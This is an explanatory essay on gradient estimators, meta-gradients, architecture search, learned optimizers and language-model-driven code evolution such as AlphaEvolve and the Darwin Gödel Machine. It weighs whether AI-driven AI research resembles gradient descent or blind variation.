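Suppose a model has one parameter and gives answer A with probability 0.2 and answer B with probability 0.8. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. If the parameter is the log-odds of A, the slope of the log-probability is 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B. The estimator multiplies this slope by the reward, which gives 0.8 when the model answers A and 0 when it answers B. Its average is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the true slope of the expected reward. Subtracting the average reward of 0.2 from both rewards leaves the estimator's average unchanged but cuts its variance by almost half.

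Evolution strategies (ES) and policy gradients use the same formula but randomize different things. ES draws the parameters from a bell curve whose slopes are known in advance, so it never differentiates the network. Policy gradients draw the answers at random and differentiate the network that produced their probabilities. Reinforcement learning of language models with policy gradients therefore falls between gradient descent and blind variation.

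Some methods now combine gradient descent and blind variation more closely. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) perturbs the weights to get varied answers, rewards them by majority vote, and then uses a policy-gradient update. According to *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026), adding noise to the weights has matched or beaten adding noise to the actions on robot benchmarks, but has rarely been used in this kind of training for language models.

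### Pretending that a choice was smooth

Sometimes the only discrete step is a choice among options, and everything after it is differentiable. Computing the exact gradient then requires evaluating the loss for every option, which usually takes too much computation. The straight-through estimator makes a hard choice in the forward pass, but computes gradients in the backward pass as if the probabilities had passed through unchanged.

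The straight-through estimator can give a gradient with the wrong sign. Let D be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let the loss be (D − 0.4)². The loss is 0.36 for D = 1 and 0.16 for D = 0, so the average loss rises with p at a slope of 0.2, and the best p is 0. The estimator uses the slope of the loss with respect to D, which is 1.2 at D = 1 and −0.8 at D = 0. At p = 0.2 these slopes average −0.4, so gradient descent would raise p until it settled at 0.4, where the average is zero.

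A newer estimator called ReinMax in effect averages the slopes at the two options. Here that gives (1.2 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.2, which is exactly right. But in *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax in a small network, versus 2.7 for straight-through. Their variants reduce the variance but add some bias.

The Gumbel-softmax method adds random noise to each option's score. Picking the option with the highest total would be equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities, but the method instead blends the options, and a temperature controls how close the blend is to a single choice. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) describes the usual trade-off, in which a low temperature gives less bias but more variance. Many implementations use the hard choice in the forward pass and the blend only in the backward pass. For that version,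 *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) argues that some bias remains even as the temperature approaches zero.

Biased gradients can still be useful. *GeoMotionGPT* (2026) describes a system that turns body movements into discrete codes. Without the straight-through step, its final reconstruction loss was 0.99 instead of 0.36, and 323 of its 512 codes went unused.

These methods also need a loss that is defined for a blend of choices, or that at least has a gradient at the discrete choice. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) points out that some scores are defined only for discrete outputs. For instance, a program that checks a proof can't evaluate a mixture of 60% of one symbol and 40% of another.

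### Gradients that carry no information

A gradient can also be smooth and stable yet nearly independent of what the network should learn. The standard example is parity, where the network must predict whether the number of ones in a secretly chosen subset of the n input bits is even or odd.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained networks large enough to represent every parity. At around 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

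Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. For instance, the parity of bits 1 and 2 matches that of bits 1 and 3 only when bits 2 and 3 are equal. The 2^n possible parities of n bits are therefore uncorrelated. The target affects the gradient only through its correlation with how the network's output responds to its weights, and that response can correlate strongly with at most a few of the parities. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G²/2^n, where G limits how strongly the output responds to the weights. The typical difference in gradient between targets is therefore at most G/32,768 for 30 bits and about 10^−15 × G for 100 bits.

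Blind search does no better, because the scores contain no more information than the gradient. A guess that gets all but one bit of the subset right still predicts only half the answers correctly, so selection can't favor guesses that are nearly right. With 30 bits, finding the subset by guessing would take about 500 million tries on average. Averaging the loss over nearby parameters doesn't help either, because the loss is already flat.

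Gaussian elimination can solve parity easily. Each example gives one equation about which bits belong to the subset, and elimination can usually solve for 30 bits with slightly more than 30 examples. It succeeds because it uses each example exactly, while gradients and scores average over the examples.

The theory doesn't fully settle what gradient descent can do. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that the 2017 result doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) must fail, because the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual examples. The older arguments also show only that for each method, there is some parity it fails to learn. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) partly closes this gap by proving that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, gradient descent with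 small random perturbations fails on every sufficiently large parity, even one fixed in advance.

Intermediate feedback makes such problems much easier. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several pictures of lines and asked whether the number that sloped upwards was odd or even. Training on the final answer alone made no progress once there were enough pictures, even after 20,000 steps. When they also supplied the slope of each line, 2,500 steps were enough.

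*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) applies the same idea to language models by showing them part of a worked solution. Researchers conjecture that standard networks need at least on the order of n^(k−1) gradient steps to learn a parity of k bits out of n, where k is two or more. For three bits out of 100, that is about 10,000 steps. If training reveals one of the three bits, a two-bit parity remains, which takes about 100 steps.

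## Whether AI design can be made differentiable

A training run is a program that ends in a single number, the final loss, so backpropagation through the whole run can in principle calculate how that loss depends on each outer-loop choice. The resulting list of slopes is called a meta-gradient. If meta-gradients took little computation and pointed the right way, the outer loop might gain some of the inner loop's speed.

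### Two training steps by hand

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, write training as a chain of updates:

sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, z)

Here sₜ is the state of training at step t (mainly the weights), hₜ is one training step, and z is the list of outer-loop choices.

Take a model with one weight w, a loss of w² and a learning rate η of 0.1. The slope of the loss is 2w, so each step subtracts 2ηw from w. Starting from w = 10, the first step leads to 8 and the second to 6.4, where the loss is 40.96. To find how this final loss depends on η, we work backwards:

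1. **Final loss.** Its slope with respect to the final weight is 2 × 6.4 = 12.8.
2. **Second step.** A small rise in η lowers the final weight by 2 × 8 = 16 times as much, which contributes 12.8 × (−16) = −204.8. The step also multiplies any change in its starting weight by 1 − 2η = 0.8, so the slope with respect to that weight is 12.8 × 0.8 = 10.24.
3. **First step.** A small rise in η lowers the weight after this step by 2 × 10 = 20 times as much, which contributes 10.24 × (−20) = −204.8.

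The meta-gradient is the sum, −409.6, so a higher learning rate would lower the final loss. Raising η to 0.11 should lower it by about 4.1, and the actual drop is 3.9.

If each step had its own learning rate, the same backward pass would give a separate slope for each rate. As with ordinary gradients, the amount of computation hardly depends on how many choices there are.

The factor of 0.8 depends on the curvature of the loss. In a network, this factor becomes a matrix containing the Hessian, and the calculation requires a backward pass over a backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues say this second-order pass takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

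### Memory, chaos and shortened runs

The calculation used the weight's value before every step, so a computer has to store or recover all those values. If one copy of a network's weights takes a gigabyte, the copies from 50,000 steps take 50 terabytes.

Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, recovered the weights by running training in reverse. They used SGD with momentum, in which each update carries over part of the previous one. With perfect arithmetic, every update can be undone. On a real computer, shrinking the carried-over part discards some digits, so they stored only those digits. When each update kept 90% of the previous one, this needed 200 times less memory than storing everything.

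Engstrom and colleagues applied checkpointing to whole training steps instead. For a run of T steps and a user-chosen k, their algorithm, REPLAY, stores on the order of k × log_k(T) states and runs the training 1 + log_k(T) times. With 10,000 steps and k = 10, that is about 40 states and five runs.

Even an exact meta-gradient can be useless if training is chaotic. Maclaurin and colleagues found that at high learning rates, the meta-gradient no longer predicted how the loss would respond to a hyperparameter change of ordinary size. To avoid this, they started with low learning rates and stopped meta-optimization when the meta-gradient began to grow. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often gave infinite meta-gradients.

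The researchers' solution was to change the training itself. They looked for "metasmooth" setups, in which two equal small changes to a choice tend to move the trained weights in the same direction. Widening the layers, scaling down the output and putting a normalisation step before the activation functions helped make a small image network metasmooth. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly, but meta-gradients are useful only with some training setups.

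Backpropagating through only the last part of a run also saves memory, but the shortened gradient is also biased. In the example above, the last step alone gives −204.8, half the true slope. In a longer run, the omitted effects can also have the opposite sign. For example, a training example may lower the loss immediately but lead to a worse model by the end. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, split training into 1, 10 or 20 segments and differentiated through one segment at a time. Segments of only a few steps gave significantly worse results.

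### Learning rates and training data

According to Maclaurin and colleagues, searches that use only scores can rarely optimise more than 10 to 20 settings. They used meta-gradients to optimise 800 learning rates at once, one for each of eight groups of weights at each of 100 training steps. They also started with ten blank images and adjusted every pixel until the images formed a useful training set for recognising digits. Both demonstrations used tiny networks and very short runs.

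Engstrom and colleagues used meta-gradients with models of up to 2 billion parameters. One of their tasks was to choose training data for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. The number of copies of each example is a whole number and has no slope. They therefore gave each example an adjustable weight in the loss, calculated the slope for that weight, and used its sign to decide whether to add or remove a copy. The table gives accuracy on a reasoning test (BBH) and a knowledge test (MMLU):

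| Training data | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS, an earlier method | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected with meta-gradients | 36.7% | 42.5% |

With 270,679 examples to choose from, estimating the slopes one at a time would have taken 270,680 fine-tuning runs. The gains were modest, with signs of overfitting to the few samples that defined the target. The method did better in a competition to select image and text data, where it beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten unselected data.

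Meta-gradient descent had no clear advantage over grid search for setting learning rates. In 50 steps, it found a schedule for a small image network that matched the best of more than 1,000 schedules in a grid search. But a grid search can run all its schedules at the same time, while meta-gradient steps must run one after another. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using their method for tuning only a few settings.

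In October 2026, Driss and colleagues reported larger gains from weighting data. They trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, on 155,577 human judgements about which of two answers was better. Weighting the judgements with meta-gradients lowered the loss on science, mathematics and coding questions to 0.578, which was 15% lower than with equal weights. The best rival method of selecting data reached 0.619. They also learned a rule that assigns weights from an example's features and can weight new data without another search.

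Two other 2026 papers use similar techniques with language models. *Retrievable Gradients* learns a separate step size for each group of weights in a small add-on to the model. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* trains a generator to write training data that gives another model a chosen property, as long as a differentiable function can measure that property.

### Architectures from a menu

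Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, made part of the choice of architecture continuous. For image networks, they searched for a small block of layers to repeat throughout the network:

1. List eight candidate operations for each connection in the block, such as different convolutions, or no connection at all.
2. Run all eight and add up their outputs, using adjustable mixing weights.
3. Alternate between a gradient step on the mixing weights and one on the network's ordinary weights.
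4. Keep the strongest operations, discard the rest, and train the resulting network from random weights.

Computing the exact gradient for a mixing weight would require training the network to completion after every change. DARTS approximates this gradient using only one training step, an extreme case of shortening the run. The method still found good image networks with far less computation than earlier searches.

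Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, then tried random architectures from the same menu with about as much computation as DARTS, and stopped training the poor ones early. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Search method | Test error | Search time in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 2.65% | 2,000 |
| Evolution | 2.55% | 3,150 |
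| DARTS | 2.76% | A few |
| Random search with early stopping | 2.85% | About the same as DARTS |

Random search did even better when all the candidates shared one set of weights, which lets researchers score many architectures without training each one separately. It then came close to DARTS on CIFAR-10 and set a new best result for automated search on Penn Treebank, a small language benchmark. *Neural Architecture Search in operational context* (2021) found that random search could also match DARTS on remote-sensing images.

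Most of the saving over the older searches therefore didn't depend on gradients for the architecture. The menu probably helped too, because people had already chosen the operations and how the blocks would fit together. Differences of a tenth of a percentage point also need caution. Li and Talwalkar saw noticeable variation between repeated runs, and none of the 12 architecture-search papers they checked had published everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

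### Optimisers that are themselves trained

Adam uses a hand-written formula to turn gradients into weight changes. A learned optimiser replaces that formula with a small neural network, which is trained by using it to train other networks and measuring how well they perform.

The most ambitious attempt is Google's VeLO. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) reported that it needed no tuning and usually beat a version of Adam tuned with 1,000 trials per problem. On more than 14% of their test tasks, it was over 16 times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. Training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), about ten times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3.

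Outside researchers have found limits to VeLO's usefulness. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that VeLO must be given the number of training steps in advance. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, report that it fails on tasks with more than 600 million parameters. When they used it to train networks to play Atari games, performance stalled well below the level reached with Adam.

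Metz and colleagues trained VeLO with an evolution strategy instead of meta-gradients from backpropagation. Huang, Thérien and colleagues explain in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) that such gradients tend to explode or vanish over long runs, so researchers in this field turned to estimates from scores. The people trying to improve gradient descent automatically therefore rely on blind perturbations. This is practical because the optimiser is small. The network in Celo2 has two layers of eight units, so the dependence on dimension matters much less than it would for a language model.

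Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo2 in 4.5 GPU-hours, using four simple image tasks. Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks in those tasks, to a lower loss than a well-tuned version of Adam reached.

The comparison with Muon, a recent optimiser designed by people, was much closer. On a language model with 124 million parameters, the best version of Celo2 reached a loss of 3.3559 and Muon reached 3.3564. Most of that version's design also comes from Muon, and the user still has to set the learning rate.

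Huang and colleagues improved Celo2 by having it imitate Muon at first and by restarting practice runs from the points where earlier runs had stopped improving. The improved optimiser beat Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters, but Muon still did best at 1.3 billion. They acknowledge that their learned optimisers adapt less well to different model sizes than the best hand-designed ones, and say they lacked the computing power to train them on larger tasks. Learned optimisers are now competitive, but these results don't suggest a large speedup.

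### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

Meta-gradients have been more successful in reinforcement learning, where designers must decide what an agent should learn from each reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* lists parts of the learning rule that researchers had already tuned by backpropagating through an agent's updates. These include how much future rewards count, extra rewards that encourage useful behaviour, and the targets for the agent's predictions.

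In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) made the learning rule trainable. According to *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of their work, a rule called Disco57 outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on Atari games. It also worked in games not used to discover it, and a second rule, discovered with a wider range of environments, did better. Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may one day lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms.

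This is the best evidence that gradients can discover part of an algorithm, not just adjust its settings. People still decided what information the rule could use, what it could change and how to measure success.

### Which choices have usable gradients

The experiments suggest a rough division:

| Outer-loop choice | Can gradients guide it? |
|---|---|
| Weights on training data | Yes, including for fine-tuning language models |
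| Learning rates | Yes, but a grid search works as well when there are few of them |
| Terms in a loss or learning rule | Yes, once people have decided what the rule may depend on |
| Operations from a fixed menu | Approximately, but random search comes close |
| The formula of an optimiser | In principle, but researchers use evolution strategies |
| Number of layers | Only if someone finds a continuous substitute |
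| A new kind of architecture, a new objective or a new idea | No |

Gradient descent can only adjust options that somebody has already written into the program. If the best operation is missing from DARTS's list of candidates, gradient descent can't add it. Similarly, a meta-gradient needs a measure of success and can't show that the measure is a poor one. None of these experiments was designed to measure how much of AI's past progress came from choices that gradients could have guided.

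Where meta-gradients work, they remove most of the penalty for having many choices, but the training still takes time. If a run takes three months, 50 consecutive meta-gradient steps through whole runs take at least 12.5 years. Splitting each run into 20 segments, as Driss and colleagues did in some experiments, would allow 50 updates in two and a half runs, or about seven and a half months, plus the time to calculate the meta-gradients. Driss and colleagues also learned data weights with smaller models and used them to train substantially larger ones, which avoids most of the wait when the choices carry over to the larger models.

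## Whether AI-driven AI research resembles gradient descent or blind variation

A meta-gradient can only adjust options that somebody has already written into a program, but a language model can write new ones. Several recent systems have a language model propose changes to code, then test each change and build on the results. This looks like evolution, except that the changes come from a model trained on much human writing about programming and mathematics. If its proposals are much better than random ones, AI design may need far fewer trials than natural selection would.

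### Campbell's criterion

Donald Campbell summed up his theory of knowledge as "blind variation and selective retention". According to *Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, a page from the systems science society ISSS, variation is blind when its source is unrelated to the conditions that favour keeping a variant.

Suppose there are 100 possible edits to a program and five of them would improve it. A blind method picks a helpful edit 5% of the time. A method that picks one 40% of the time isn't blind, even though most of its edits fail, because its choices are correlated with success.

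Variation can be blind without being random, as when someone searches a grid square by square. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) admits that he once wrongly equated the two. He adds that Campbell never defined "blind" precisely, and proposes a scale based on v, the creator's prior knowledge of how useful an idea will be. At v = 0 the idea is completely blind, and at v = 1 the creator already knows the result. When James Watson used models to work out how DNA bases pair, he knew that one of four combinations had to fit, so v was about 0.25 for each.

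Simonton defines the creativity of an idea as

(1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

where p is the probability of thinking of it straight away and u is how useful it turns out to be. An idea that its creator knows will work therefore has no creativity at all, and the most creative ideas have to be blind. That follows from the definition, so it isn't evidence about how research works. But it does suggest that a model's knowledge may help most with changes similar to ones people have already tried.

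### What to measure

The most obvious measure is the share of proposals that improve the score. That share should be compared with the success rate of random changes, which depends on what is being changed. Very small random changes to a network's weights can help almost half the time, but changing a random character in a program's code usually stops it from running.

A better measure is how much a method gains over random mutation at the same cost. Suppose 1% of random edits help, compared with 20% of a model's edits, and the model charges 10 cents to write each one. The advantage then depends on the price of a test:

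| Cost of one test | Improvements per $100, random edits | Improvements per $100, model's edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 100 | 182 |
| $1 | 1 | 18 |
| $10 | 0.1 | 2 |

The model is about 20 times as good as chance when tests are expensive, but less than twice as good when tests cost almost nothing, because most of the money then pays for writing the edits.

The resemblance also depends on whether the AI uses failed proposals to choose the next one. A model that answers the same question 1,000 times without seeing any results makes informed guesses, but the guesses don't improve.

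### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system that proposes, scores and keeps programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores any version automatically.
2. AlphaEvolve picks one program from its database to modify, and a few others as inspiration.
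3. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, with any background the person has provided.
4. A language model writes a set of edits.
5. AlphaEvolve runs the edited program, scores it, and adds promising versions to the database.

One example shows why these edits aren't blind. The prompt contains a small image classifier, and the model generates a proposal to add layers and switch from Adam to a variant with weight decay, described as generally better. The model could only have learned that from earlier work on other networks.

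AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method that also works on larger matrices was 56 years old and needed 49. AlphaEvolve started from an ordinary gradient-based program for finding such methods. Over 15 rounds of edits, it changed the optimiser, the starting values and the loss, among other things. The program used gradients to search for methods, but AlphaEvolve had only scores and the language model's knowledge to guide its edits to the program.

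AlphaEvolve also improved the training of Gemini, the model that writes its edits. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made that operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Finding it took days, while engineers would have needed months. This is a case of AI speeding up AI development, but a small one, since it would take 69 successive 1% savings to halve the training time.

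### Where AlphaEvolve's gains come from

Novikov and colleagues repeated two of AlphaEvolve's mathematical searches, removing one component of the system at a time. AlphaEvolve did worse when it always started from the original program and when it got no background information. On matrix multiplication, they also tried using only a small language model, and the results were worse. So both the accumulated programs and the quality of the proposals matter.

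None of these tests replaced the language model with random edits, so they don't measure its advantage over blind mutation. Comparing AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, gives a rough indication of how much the model matters. FunSearch used small models and needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. But AlphaEvolve also has richer prompts and can edit whole files, so the reduction can't be attributed to the better model alone.

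In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) examined how much the evolutionary part contributes by comparing ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. The first samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The second samples a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran without errors, and samples another batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs until the final choice.

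Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the batch method did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the counts could easily change. Still, if ShinkaEvolve's results came mostly from selection, the simple methods should have done much worse.

Selection seems to help on some problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a naive baseline needed more than twice as many evaluations as its full evolutionary system to pack 26 circles into a square equally well. That gain is useful, but much smaller than the factors of thousands or billions that separate blind search from gradients in large networks.

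Human input to the search can matter more. With expert hints in its prompt, ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in all three runs, but with minimal hints it did so in only one of three. On another problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider range of solutions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482, a further improvement roughly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

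*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, similarly found that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve automates the trials, but people still have to define what counts as success.

Literature searches can also improve the proposals. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes DeepEvolve, which looks up research before it edits code. If the reported figures are percentages, then on a task of predicting molecular properties, all of its candidates beat the starting program when it did this research, compared with 24% when it didn't. These figures cover only the candidates DeepEvolve kept, so the share among all its proposals may be lower.

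### A coding agent that edits itself

In AlphaEvolve the language model edits somebody else's program, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own. Its name comes partly from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

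The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, usually one that scores well and has few descendants. A language model uses that agent's logs from earlier tests to propose a new feature, and the agent adds the feature to its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

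After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran restricted versions on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a test with several programming languages:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
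| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row suggests that agents which have improved themselves also become better at making improvements. They break themselves less often too. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made all the edits. (These figures don't tell us how many new agents were better than their parents.)

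The last two rows show why a score is a poor substitute for a gradient. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a search that built only on the top-scoring agent would have abandoned them. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to account for this by judging agents partly by their descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

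Some of the gain comes from selecting an agent that scored well partly by luck. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. The improvements also transferred unevenly between models. The best SWE-bench agent raised the SWE-bench score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. The best Polyglot agent, which had also evolved with a different model, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

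By Campbell's criterion, the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits aren't blind, because each begins with an attempt to work out why the agent failed. But the system only improves the code around its language model, which is much easier than improving the model itself. It never changes the model's weights or the rules for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for future work because it takes so much computation.

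### Written criticism in place of a gradient

Some systems go further and imitate backpropagation with words. In TextGrad, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in 2024, one language model criticises the final output and passes suggestions back to the earlier steps that produced it.

Suppose a language model uses one prompt to summarise a report and a second to answer a question from the summary, and the answer gives the wrong year. A critic finds that the summary left out the date and suggests adding an instruction to the first prompt to keep all dates. A score of zero alone would not have shown which prompt to change, or how.

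This criticism does part of what backpropagation does by attributing errors to particular components. But unlike a gradient, which is calculated, it is a model's opinion, and following it may make the system worse if the model has identified the wrong prompt as the cause. Advice such as "keep all dates" also has no slope from which to predict how much the score will rise, so the system still has to test the change.

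Even so, this kind of feedback can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. *GEPA* (2025) describes a method that has a language model reflect in writing on its attempts, then revises the prompt accordingly. On six tasks it beat the reinforcement-learning method GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. GRPO made 24,000 attempts in one comparison, and a 35th of that is fewer than 700.

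GEPA rewrites a model's instructions, while GRPO adjusts its weights. Better instructions can bring out a skill the model already has, but they probably can't replace training when the skill is missing. GEPA's result is therefore strong evidence that explanations can be more useful than scores, but weaker evidence about how to build a more capable model.

### Three ways to read the evidence

One reading is that these systems use what a language model has learned to guide their search. Novikov and colleagues say that older evolutionary methods relied on handwritten, hard-to-design rules for mutating programs, whereas AlphaEvolve draws on the model's knowledge of the world.

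If that is right, gradient descent influences the outer loop indirectly, because it trained the model that makes the proposals. The gradients in that training improved the model's predictions of text, including a large written record of what people have tried. They didn't measure how the next AI system would respond to a change in its design.

On the second reading, the whole process is natural selection with better mutations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve this way, with a language model that "mutates" programs and an evaluator as the fitness function. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) similarly calls the models in an earlier system "intelligent mutation operators".

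Campbell's followers can defend this reading even when the mutations are well informed. *The Principle of Blind Variation* accepts that people rarely try things at random, but argues that their expectations come from earlier trial and error. The blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* disputes the related claim that Campbell counted a program's rules of thumb as blind whenever they might be wrong. Such a weak sense of "blind" would cover almost any guess, so it wouldn't help us estimate how many trials research will take.

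A third possibility is that research resembles neither process closely enough for the comparison to be useful. Gabora (2013) made this objection to Campbell's theory of creativity, using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* as an example. Each sketch changed the standard by which Picasso judged the next, so the sketches weren't competing under one fixed test. Research often works this way too, as when a failed experiment leads someone to ask a different question. The objection applies less to AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, because people fix the test before the search begins.

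The first reading fits these systems best, because Gideoni's simple methods did well with almost no selection and AlphaEvolve did worse with a weaker model. The search still differs from gradient descent, because a good proposal only raises the odds that a trial will succeed.

### How the cost of trials limits speed

Suppose a lab wants to make ten improvements, each building on the one before. Every trial takes a day and costs $1,000. The lab can run one trial at a time, or 20 at once, in which case it keeps one success from each round and starts the next round from there:

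| Share of trials that succeed | One at a time | 20 at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27 years, $10 million | 505 days, $10.1 million |
| 5% | 200 days, $200,000 | 16 days, $312,000 |
| 50% | 20 days, $20,000 | 10 days, $200,000 |

At a 5% success rate, an improvement takes 20 trials on average, so ten improvements take 200. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 5% makes the research about 50 times as fast when trials run one at a time, and about 32 times as fast when 20 run at once.

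However good the proposals are, ten improvements that depend on one another take at least ten days, because each needs its own one-day test. Only a faster test, or a way to make several improvements in one trial, would lower that minimum. It would be ten months if each trial were a one-month training run. With one-minute trials, run one at a time, even the 0.1% search would finish in about a week.

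The published systems fall between these extremes. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing on each candidate because it needs only thousands of candidates. At that rate, 1,000 candidates would take 100,000 hours, and a million, which FunSearch might need, would take 100 million. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested 80 agents, two at a time, in about two weeks, or roughly eight hours per agent.

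Noisy scores increase the compute a search needs. Gideoni and colleagues also tested automated searches for better ways to organise a model's attempts at competition mathematics, scoring each design with three runs through the questions. On a 30-question test, chance could move such a score by about five percentage points, so the best of 20 equally good designs could look about ten points better than it was. On new questions, every design that the searches picked did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. More runs per design would have reduced the noise, but each trial would have used more compute.

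### Which tasks have fast scores

AI research includes work with very different tests:

| Task | How to test a proposal | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Packing circles or finding other mathematical objects | Run a program that checks the rules | Seconds to minutes |
| Speeding up a matrix operation | Time it on the chip and check the output | Seconds to minutes |
| Assigning jobs to machines in a data centre | Simulate it with past workloads | Minutes to hours |
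| Improving a coding agent | Run it on a set of software tasks | Hours |
| Choosing an architecture or training method | Train networks with it, small ones first | Hours to months |
| Choosing what to study, or what a good model should do | No agreed automatic test | Unknown |

The waits are rough estimates. AlphaEvolve's best results come from the first three rows, where a program can score each candidate without human help. Novikov and colleagues say the system cannot handle tasks that need manual experiments.

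Work from the upper rows can still help with the lower ones. Faster matrix operations shorten every training run, including those that test new architectures. But AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which would shorten a three-month run by less than a day.
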